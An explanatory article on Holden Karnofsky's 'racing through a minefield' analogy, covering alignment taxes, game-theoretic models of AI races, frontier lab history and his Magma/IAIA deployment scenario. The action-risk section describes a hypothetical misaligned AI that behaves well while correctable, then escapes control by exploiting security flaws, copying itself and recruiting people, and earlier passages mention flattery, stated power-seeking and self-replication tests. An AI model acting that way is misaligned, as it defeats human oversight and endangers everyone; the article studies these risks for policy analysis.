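# Racing through a minefield: the picture of cautious and incautious AI developers

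## Background: the question facing AI developers in late 2022

In December 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), compared the development of very powerful AI to racing through a minefield. Each developer wants to be ahead of the others, but any developer that moves too fast can cause a disaster for all of them. Stopping may not be safer, because a careful developer that drops out leaves the lead to careless ones. A company or government that takes the danger seriously therefore has to decide how fast to go without knowing which steps are dangerous or how far its rivals have got.

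### The alignment problem and the deployment problem

The worry in late 2022 was about transformative AI, which did not yet exist. The term means AI able to automate most of what people do to advance science and technology, with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. Some of the people building AI expected it fairly soon. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of strategy by the AI company Anthropic, gives their reasoning. In the mid-2010s some of Anthropic's future staff noticed that larger AI systems did consistently better, and that the computing power behind the largest ones was growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a system improves as its size and training data grow. If the trend continued, AI might equal people at most intellectual tasks within a decade.

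Anthropic added two fair cautions: almost everyone who has called their own work one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong, and a company that builds AI may be biased about where AI is heading. Someone who thinks the extrapolation fails has much less reason to worry about the minefield, because the mines represent failures of systems far more capable than those of 2022.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They first train a large language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Then they adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This selects for answers people approve of, which is not quite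 the same as selecting for the aims people want.

AI systems had already shown mild versions of the problem. Anthropic's list included unreliability, flattery of the user and a stated desire for power. A system more capable than its makers would be hard for them to check. Anthropic compared this to a chess novice, who has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. The company also warned that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist, which makes good behaviour in today's tests weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

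The alignment problem is how to build a powerful AI system that behaves as its developers intend. The deployment problem is how and when to build and use powerful AI when developers are unsure how safe it is and how much progress their rivals have made.

Even if one company finds a reliable way to align its AI systems, others may still deploy dangerous ones. Competitors may not know the method, may not believe they need it, or may skip it to save money. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) therefore treats alignment and deployment as successive problems. The first is to develop safe AI of roughly human ability, and the second is to reduce the risk that someone in the world deploys a dangerous system even though a safe design exists. Karnofsky thought it plausible that aligning systems of roughly human ability would prove trivial, and also plausible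 that it would prove extremely hard. Even if it were trivial, someone would still have to deal with developers who didn't do it.

Both problems arise first at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. Frontier companies encounter new dangers before anyone else, and they are also the ones that could lose their lead over competitors.

### What caution costs

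Most of the conflict between being careful and being ahead would disappear if safety required no sacrifice. Researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The glossary entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and reasoning, describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer has no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while with the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance. The cases of practical interest fall between these extremes.

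A more detailed breakdown from around the end of 2022 is Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Leike wrote while he worked on safety at OpenAI. He separated three costs:

- A development tax is the staff time, computing power and payment of human raters that go into alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, was 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop.
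- A performance tax is lost ability. Leike proposed measuring it in computing power. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer in order to match the unaligned model, it uses double the computing power, a tax of 100 per cent.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. Collecting human examples and comparisons, training on them and evaluating the result took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, with data and code to reuse, the company could produce a pretty good model in three.

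Leike did not expect that last improvement to carry over indefinitely. Once models do tasks that people struggle to grade, developers need new training methods, and the infrastructure for those methods was still being built.

In a competitive market, customers can switch suppliers easily, so Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive if a rival sold a similar model without one. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Both competitors saw wider adoption, but Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is suggestive at best.

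The alignment tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. Human raters even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to do some alignment work. It is much less clear that they have one to protect against dangers customers never see, such as a system that behaves well only until it has the means to behave badly.

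Developers can bear much larger costs for systems that do not compete for customers. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. If the research needed for each new model would normally cost 1 per cent of the model's development budget, a tax of 1,000 per cent for using only well-aligned systems would raise that to 11 per cent, which a developer might well accept. Delays are harder to accept than extra spending. Leike wrote that if alignment research cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, and he expected coordinating that to be very difficult.

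According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its next large model, in August 2022. OpenAI then engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to look for ways the model could do harm. It trained the model to refuse some of the requests they identified, and testing continued as it added safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. It found them ineffective at this, but it could not train them further for the task and had no access to the final version. OpenAI therefore called for more experiments before anyone drew a firm conclusion.

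OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety work. One reason it gave for taking the time was the fear that racing would lower safety standards. Caution does not account for the whole delay, since training during those months also made the model more helpful. But for much of that time, OpenAI held back a stronger model than the ones it offered the public.

Anthropic had made a similar sacrifice when it used the first version of Claude, a language model it trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. A company that keeps its models and papers to itself gives up revenue, feedback from users and some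 of the reputation that attracts researchers, though nobody can reliably estimate the total loss.

### The developers at the end of 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model related to InstructGPT, on November 30, 2022. The company called it a free research preview and said it wanted to learn from users about the system's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). VentureBeat's launch-day article, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, treated it as an early demo.

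When the public first tried ChatGPT, the model behind those rumours had finished training three months earlier, and Claude had existed for about half a year. At least two companies therefore had capable systems that outsiders could not use, and a rival that judged OpenAI by its products would have placed it a generation behind its real position. Companies were routinely uncertain about their rivals' progress, and that uncertainty could make a nervous company hurry as easily as it could calm it.

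The main developers were OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, still operated separately from Google's own AI research. Leike noted that all four had studied how much aligning a model reduces its performance.

A group of OpenAI employees left in late 2020 to found Anthropic, the newest of these developers. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy* that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research. Yet Anthropic also built frontier models, because it believed some safety research requires them.

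The people in charge generally did not dismiss the danger. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, host Rob Wiblin recalled that the leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all been somewhat anxious about advanced AI in 2019 to 2021. Karnofsky only partly agreed, because he thought some people who claimed to want a slowdown had not really been thinking that way.

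### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky came to the subject as a funder. He co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which he started with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He was Open Philanthropy's chief executive and later its co-chief executive. The Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, ranks Open Philanthropy among the largest philanthropic funders of work to reduce AI risk since 2015.

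He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He was later a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments. Mathews and Goldman reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of technical staff. Much of his work there concerns the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published document that sets out the safeguards more capable models require.

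When he published the analogy, Karnofsky did not work for an AI developer, but he had close ties to two of them. He disclosed the most important ties in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, writing that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was a co-founder and the President of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He accepted that this might affect his views, but he did not think readers could safely infer from it what he believed about particular companies. He added in a footnote that he and his wife would still be married even if he disagreed sharply with Anthropic's strategy. He had also once been roommates with Dario Amodei.

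In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pressed Karnofsky about his family's financial stake, which Wiblin put in the tens of millions of dollars and conceivably the hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate. He said he had never cared much about money but did not expect anyone to believe him. He said people should examine his arguments and allow for how his position might distort them.

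That is reasonable advice. The idea that a careful developer may do harm by dropping out is financially convenient for the family of a part-owner of Anthropic, a company that presents itself as careful. The OpenAI shares complicate this a little, since they also gave the household a stake in one of Anthropic's main rivals.

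## Earlier accounts of a race in which caution costs speed, 2013 to 2022

Nine years before Karnofsky, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described AI development as a race in which caution slows developers down, and modelled it as a small mathematical game. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, published the paper as a report, and it appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Many later models of AI competition start from it.

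### Two teams and a lead

In the game, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Raising s always lowers a team's score, so no team can avoid the alignment tax.

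A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without tempting the follower to overtake. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader avoids disaster with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower is indifferent when s − D = s(1 − e), which gives

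s = D/e,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is any more careful than this, the follower does better by overtaking. With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Follower's payoff, whether it overtakes or stays behind | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so the chance of disaster rises from one in five to four in five only because the teams mind losing more. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

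In this example, the leader takes fewer precautions because the follower might overtake it, though the follower never does. The leader would prefer total safety, but in the last row it accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster because anything safer would let a team taking even fewer precautions win.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, so the size of the lead varied. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking, and in every version of the game a higher μ makes a disaster less likely. When μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

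They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own, under different assumptions about what the teams know. For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
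| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only teams that know they are weak cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety a little, and it adds danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut safety a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the teams would be better off not knowing, although at low enmity and low μ it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability. Their suggestions included merging teams,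 building trust and, in some situations, keeping capabilities secret, though they recognised that secrecy can also get in the way of trust.

Later work suggests that the information result is rather fragile. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied countries racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They varied how decisive the race was, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. On balance, public information was less risky than private information unless the race was highly decisive.

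In the 2013 game the highest score always wins, however small the lead, so the game describes the extreme case in which information does the most harm. Its advice to keep capabilities secret therefore deserves little weight from someone who expects several AI companies to share the market.

### Laggards and safety research

In the 2013 race, a bigger lead always makes things safer. However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that whether a bigger lead makes a race safer depends on how desperate and how capable the laggard is. Their paper is a draft from November 2022, a month before Karnofsky published his analogy, and they marked it as preliminary.

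Their model has two countries and runs over many rounds. Each country starts with some level of knowledge about the technology and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each round. It then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both countries. The technology is completely safe at the top level of knowledge, which gives both countries a reason to wait.

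A laggard that is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners on safety, so it doesn't. One that is closer and badly wants to win may deploy the most powerful version of its technology because it has few other chances of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and the overall risk would fall. A close race is therefore safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective, and more dangerous otherwise.

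The leader may also deploy early, partly to end the race before a desperate laggard causes a disaster. This is close to the reasoning that worries critics of AI companies, in which a developer takes a risk it would rather avoid because it expects a rival to take a worse one.

There is a little experimental evidence about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move a step and a half and receive a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

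The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In exploratory analyses, players chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had just done so, and more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, though the effect of position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about races in which a disaster harms everyone.

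Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because countries may then deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. This matters for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with better safety research.

In one example, enmity is 0.3. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, both countries can hold off while one is ahead, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, they deploy the powerful version if they are level. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. A research advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster.

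A big enough safety advance avoids this problem. Once countries are deploying the most powerful version at every stage, further safety improvements can only reduce the risk. Countries reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so partial safety advances are more likely to increase the risk between mild rivals than between bitter ones. Lowering enmity never increases the risk. All these results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real competitors could do worse.

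The alignment tax is what developers give up to make a system aligned. A method that mostly works and keeps this tax low helps by making caution easier, but it may also remove a developer's reason for delaying a system that still isn't safe enough.

### Whether one developer's restraint slows the others

The teams in the 2013 game choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold.

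The firms' behaviour depends on how this risk compares with the profits they would give up by slowing down. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and fall at rate β as its rival's capability increases. If both slow from full speed (1) to the pace of safety (g), each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses more, (1 − g)α.

When the risk is below the lower of these amounts, the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them permanently at the pace of safety. When it is above the higher amount, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader at the threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

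Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range. They set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and they set the risk at 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. That is about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. If two firms begin level and both keep to the pace of safety, the formula gives each of them 0.4, or 16 per cent more than racing. Both firms would prefer to be careful, but neither has a reason to slow down first unless it expects the other to follow.

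*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker. Its players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit winners and losers alike and waiting doesn't protect anyone from a rival's mistakes. The result depends on whether holding back reduces the danger that a developer itself faces. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, at least until the rival catches up. Slowing down achieves nothing if the rival would cause the same disaster just as soon.

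*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its game resembles the 2013 one, but each country chooses between a halt with no risk and a race in which the winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The loser of a safe contest keeps part of the value, so a country that doesn't much mind coming second has good reason to avoid risking a catastrophe.

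Several recent models support the 2013 finding that more competitors usually mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. As the number of firms grows, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account of the work by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

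According to the same account, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety work should lead its competitors to slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), however, when one firm adopts the pace that would be best for all firms together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

Gan estimates the gap for three companies that start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, would lower the chance only to about 54 per cent.

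These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan attributes most of the extra speed to the contest for commercial leadership, but this result partly follows from Gan's decision to set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the assumed racing speed. The comparison between one company's restraint and a shared rule is more useful than the percentages.

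Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can cause firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition may sometimes delay deployment instead, because firms may hold back to learn about the dangers from their rivals' experiments.

The newer models also change the advice on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that can hide their latest systems for a fixed time before deploying them. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay makes mutual restraint impossible, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Firms in this model use information to check that a rival is keeping to the slower pace, while teams in the 2013 game use it to judge how hard they need to compete.

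Holding back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Anthropic did with Claude in late 2022, can also make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to slow down.

### A promise and two arguments

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI proposed one way out of the race. It worried that late-stage AGI development might become a competition with too little time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

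In terms of the 2013 game, the promise would remove a competitor and reduce OpenAI's enmity towards the leading team almost to zero, both of which usually make the race safer. But OpenAI would have to judge which projects deserved help and how close they were to success, and companies knew little about each other's progress. The clause also did not cover a careless project that was about to win, the case in which dropping out looks dangerous.

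In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety even if all of them would be better off investing more. They wrote that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do the same and if cooperation brings large shared benefits. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone, gains little by taking advantage of careful rivals, and has a lot to lose if nobody is careful.

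Enmity is therefore only one of several things developers could try to change. The three authors suggested correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more outside oversight and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. Fudenberg and Koh's example shows why trust matters too. The leader there gives up very little by slowing down, but it still won't slow down if it expects its rival to keep racing.

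Karnofsky contrasted two ways of thinking about powerful AI in *Making the Best of the Most Important Century*, a September 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. In the "competition" frame, the main question is who develops it first and gains power from it, so people want their own country or company to move quickly. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that developers build it before anyone knows how to do so safely, so people want more time and cooperation.

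The two frames can recommend opposite actions. Karnofsky thought people would tend to overweight the competition frame, partly because beating the wrong people to a prize is more exciting than helping everyone avoid a shared disaster. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of competition has something like a high e, which in the 2013 formula can do a lot of damage even when nobody wants a disaster.

### What the minefield keeps and what it drops

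Karnofsky's 2022 analogy has the same basic conflict between caution and speed as the models. In both, how cautious a developer can be without falling behind depends on how close its rivals are.

The teams in the 2013 game know exactly how much danger they are accepting when they choose s, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see where the safety threshold is. People crossing a minefield don't know where the mines are, so the leader can't calculate a safe speed from the size of its lead, and a developer that has come through several risky steps may only have been lucky. The 2013 game also has one winner and one possible disaster, whereas in a minefield any team, even one that is behind, can set off a mine at any point.

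Karnofsky also supposed that some developers take the danger much more seriously than others. The teams in the 2013 model differ in capability, but they all have the same enmity and the same dislike of disaster.

If one of the two teams in the 2013 game drops out, the other has no rival and can take every precaution, so the risk of disaster falls to zero. In Karnofsky's picture, the remaining developer may still be careless because it doesn't believe in the danger. The case for a careful company staying in the race depends heavily on that difference, and also on the company being right that it is the careful one.

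## Karnofsky's two statements of the problem, September and December 2022

In September 2022, Karnofsky posted *Nearcast-based "deployment problem" analysis* on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. In it, he worked out at length what a careful company should do if it was ahead in AI development. His December essay, which presents the minefield analogy, is a shorter version for general readers and leaves out some of the most uncomfortable parts.

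Karnofsky uses "nearcast" to mean an attempt to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The people in such a scenario mostly have to work with the training methods, companies and governments of 2022.

### Magma and IAIA

Magma, the fictional company at the centre of the scenario, has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Rivals are unlikely to deploy a comparable system within six months, but one may well do so within two years. Karnofsky took the company's name and its training method from an earlier scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The method extends the human-feedback training used for InstructGPT to a wide range of tasks, and it has the same weakness of rewarding whatever people approve of.

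Magma is better placed than any real company was at the time, because it knows roughly how far ahead it is. Its head start applies only to its first transformative system, so the story can run longer than two years as Magma tries to stay ahead with later, better systems.

The other main character is IAIA, an imaginary International AI Agency named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and criticises or shuts down the dangerous ones. Karnofsky left its legal form open. It could range from a private non-profit, which companies allow to inspect them, to a body backed by treaty.

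Karnofsky mostly imagined that IAIA's power would come from its reputation. It would employ leading experts, and governments would normally follow its recommendations. It could also reward companies for cooperating. Its endorsement might, for example, help them recruit good staff or get computing power from suppliers that favour approved developers. He acknowledged that IAIA was more speculative than Magma and unlike anything that existed, so it stretches the assumption of a world much like today's.

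He also assumed that Magma and IAIA are both good actors, meaning that they both intend to do what they can to bring about a good long-run outcome for humanity and actually do it, and that each believes this of the other. Karnofsky called this setup relatively rosy and chose it because it brings out the largest number of possible strategies. If the two trusted each other less, Magma would have to rely more on steps that don't need IAIA's help.

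This is a reasonable way to find out what good actors could achieve, but it can't help an outsider, or even a company's own staff, tell whether a real company resembles Magma.

### Action risk and inaction risk

Action risk is the risk that Magma's own system causes a catastrophe. Magma might train a very capable system and set it to work on something useful, such as curing cancer, without realising that training has given it aims nobody intended. The system behaves well while people can correct it, but stops behaving well when it finds a way to take control from them. Karnofsky thought free access to the internet might be enough for it to take control. A misaligned system could use security flaws to spread, make copies of itself until they rivalled the human population in number, and persuade some people to help it.

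If Magma's leaders decide not to build anything so dangerous, they face inaction risk, the risk that someone else causes the catastrophe because Magma held back. Karnofsky thought this was arguably the greater risk, since a developer willing to deploy powerful AI when Magma isn't may well be less careful in general. In principle, Magma should deploy a system when holding it back is riskier than deploying it. In 2023, people tried to quantify this comparison.

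Inaction risk is harder to judge than action risk. Magma can study its own system, though its test results may be misleading. To estimate inaction risk, it has to know how close its rivals are, how careful they will be and whether anyone could stop them, and much of that information is secret. Overestimating inaction risk also favours the course that makes Magma richer and more powerful.

A very powerful and reliably aligned system could reduce both risks, because Magma could use it without causing a disaster and also use it against dangers created by others. Most of Karnofsky's scenario is about how to get such a system and what to do with it.

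### The three phases

In Phase 1, nobody yet has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works mainly on alignment. It also needs very good security to stop thieves from copying its systems and to keep systems that may be misaligned from escaping. It looks for deals with competitors that would reduce the pressure to hurry, and it shares information that makes everyone safer, such as evidence about how serious the danger is.

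IAIA tries to learn how close each major project is to transformative AI and how thoroughly its developers test for danger. It presses developers to improve precautions that fall short.

Phase 2 starts when Magma has a transformative system it can trust but less careful developers may still deploy dangerous ones. Karnofsky expected a series of alignment problems, because methods that work on one system may fail on a more capable one. He therefore preferred not to describe the start of Phase 2 as the moment when someone solves the alignment problem.

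Magma now uses its safe AI to reduce inaction risk. The AI can do more alignment research, find and fix security flaws that a misaligned system would exploit, and look for signs that such a system is already active. Magma also sells it widely, so that dangerous systems face competition when they try to make money or gain influence. IAIA could require any sufficiently capable system to score at least as well on alignment tests as it would have if its developer had used the best known methods. It might also reserve some of the most useful products for countries that admit its inspectors.

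Throughout this phase, Magma keeps making its systems more capable, because the plan depends on safe AI staying ahead of dangerous AI. So a careful company that succeeds at alignment still can't leave the race, and it may have to solve harder alignment problems at a pace its rivals partly determine.

Karnofsky saw several ways for the plan to fail. Alignment might become too difficult for Magma to keep making safe systems quickly enough. Incautious developers might spend more and overtake it. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a dangerous system could do catastrophic damage even if safe systems had several times its resources.

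By Phase 3, the risk of misaligned AI is very low everywhere. People might still use well-aligned AI to seize power, and Karnofsky expected some individuals and governments to try. In general, he wanted to leave existing governments in place and let humanity as a whole decide how to improve on them. But if several groups made credible bids for lasting control of the world, he thought companies such as Magma might support a coalition they considered beneficial. That would give a private company an extraordinary political role, and it is one of the places where the assumption of good actors matters most.

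### Drastic measures

In either of the first two phases, Magma or IAIA might conclude that someone is about to deploy a dangerous system and that ordinary measures won't prevent it. IAIA could then recommend that governments suppress AI development around the world by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. Karnofsky cited as precedents the suppression of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer.

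A warning of this kind could easily backfire. A government told that AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone may decide to deploy the most advanced systems it can before its rivals do. Karnofsky therefore wanted whoever gave the warning to have good relationships with important governments well beforehand.

Karnofsky also considered what might happen if others were about to deploy systems even more likely to cause a catastrophe. Magma and IAIA might then have to argue for taking a real risk with a system that could itself be catastrophically misaligned. He called this a true last resort and wanted a high bar for it, because anyone in that position would tend to believe the world was better off if they acted first.

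The leader in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model sometimes deploys early for a similar reason. This reasoning is particularly dangerous when two companies apply it to each other. Each may deploy a system it considers unsafe because it believes the other is about to deploy a worse one, and at least one of them will be wrong.

Despite these possibilities, Karnofsky thought in 2022 that it was too early to push for a real regulator like IAIA or for governments to regulate AI heavily. He wanted people to prepare first by developing ways to monitor AI projects and measure how dangerous a system is, and by training people whom both companies and governments would trust.

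### Magma's chances

Karnofsky had earlier written a companion piece about how Magma might align its AI, which left out IAIA. Two forecasters who studied it estimated the probability that Magma would avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. One put it at 25 per cent and thought that a few months of full-time study might move that to anywhere between 10 and 50. The other put it at 56 per cent, with a range of 42 to 78.

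The more pessimistic forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance to some unforeseen theoretical insight, and 5 per cent to each of three more specific routes to alignment. He thought Magma could hold off other developers' misaligned AI for a few extra years at most, because defending against it would probably be harder than building it.

The more optimistic forecaster thought there was a 10 to 60 per cent chance that Magma's AI would follow its developers' intentions without months of special work. If it didn't, she thought there was an even chance that Magma would have useful AI research assistants. She put the chance of fixing the problem at 50 to 90 per cent with the assistants and 10 per cent without them.

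These are personal judgements based on very little data. Still, the forecasters' central estimates of the chance of failure range from 44 to 75 per cent, even for a company that takes the danger seriously and has a head start of at least six months.

The forecasters also doubted that the size of the safety effort would make much difference. One thought that losing half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, would remove about 3 per cent of whatever chance of success there was, and the other thought 0.4 per cent. The pessimist reasoned that the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no one can control. Karnofsky was more hopeful. He considered the risk serious but not inevitable, and thought that taking it more seriously would probably reduce it.

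### The premises of the December essay

Karnofsky published *Racing through a minefield* on his blog on 22 December 2022. The essay presents the problem without Magma or IAIA. According to TYPE III AUDIO, which published a recording of it, the essay became a reading for the AI Safety Fundamentals governance course. Many people new to the field have therefore probably met the problem in this form.

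Karnofsky started from three premises. The first is that transformative AI may arrive soon, meaning within this century. This is much weaker than the September scenario's assumption that one company is within a year of building it. The second is that there is a significant risk that such AI would be misaligned and overpower humanity, and that preventing this might take a lot of extra work. The third, ambiguity, is that people may find it very hard to tell whether a system is dangerous.

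The argument depends on all three. If transformative AI is a very long way off, there may be time to build something like IAIA before anyone has to choose between the two risks. If AI systems turn out to be aligned without extra work, careful developers give up nothing. And if it were obvious which systems were dangerous, even a selfish developer would usually have reason to avoid them. When the danger is ambiguous, sensible people can disagree about whether to deploy the same system, and the money and power on offer encourage them to believe that deploying it is safe. Karnofsky thought some might deploy a system even if they believed doing so was risky for the world.

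He then divided the companies, governments and other actors involved into cautious ones, which take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, which don't. He hoped that, at any given time, the cautious actors together would have enough power to contain the incautious ones. Containing them means stopping them from deploying misaligned AI, or stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe.

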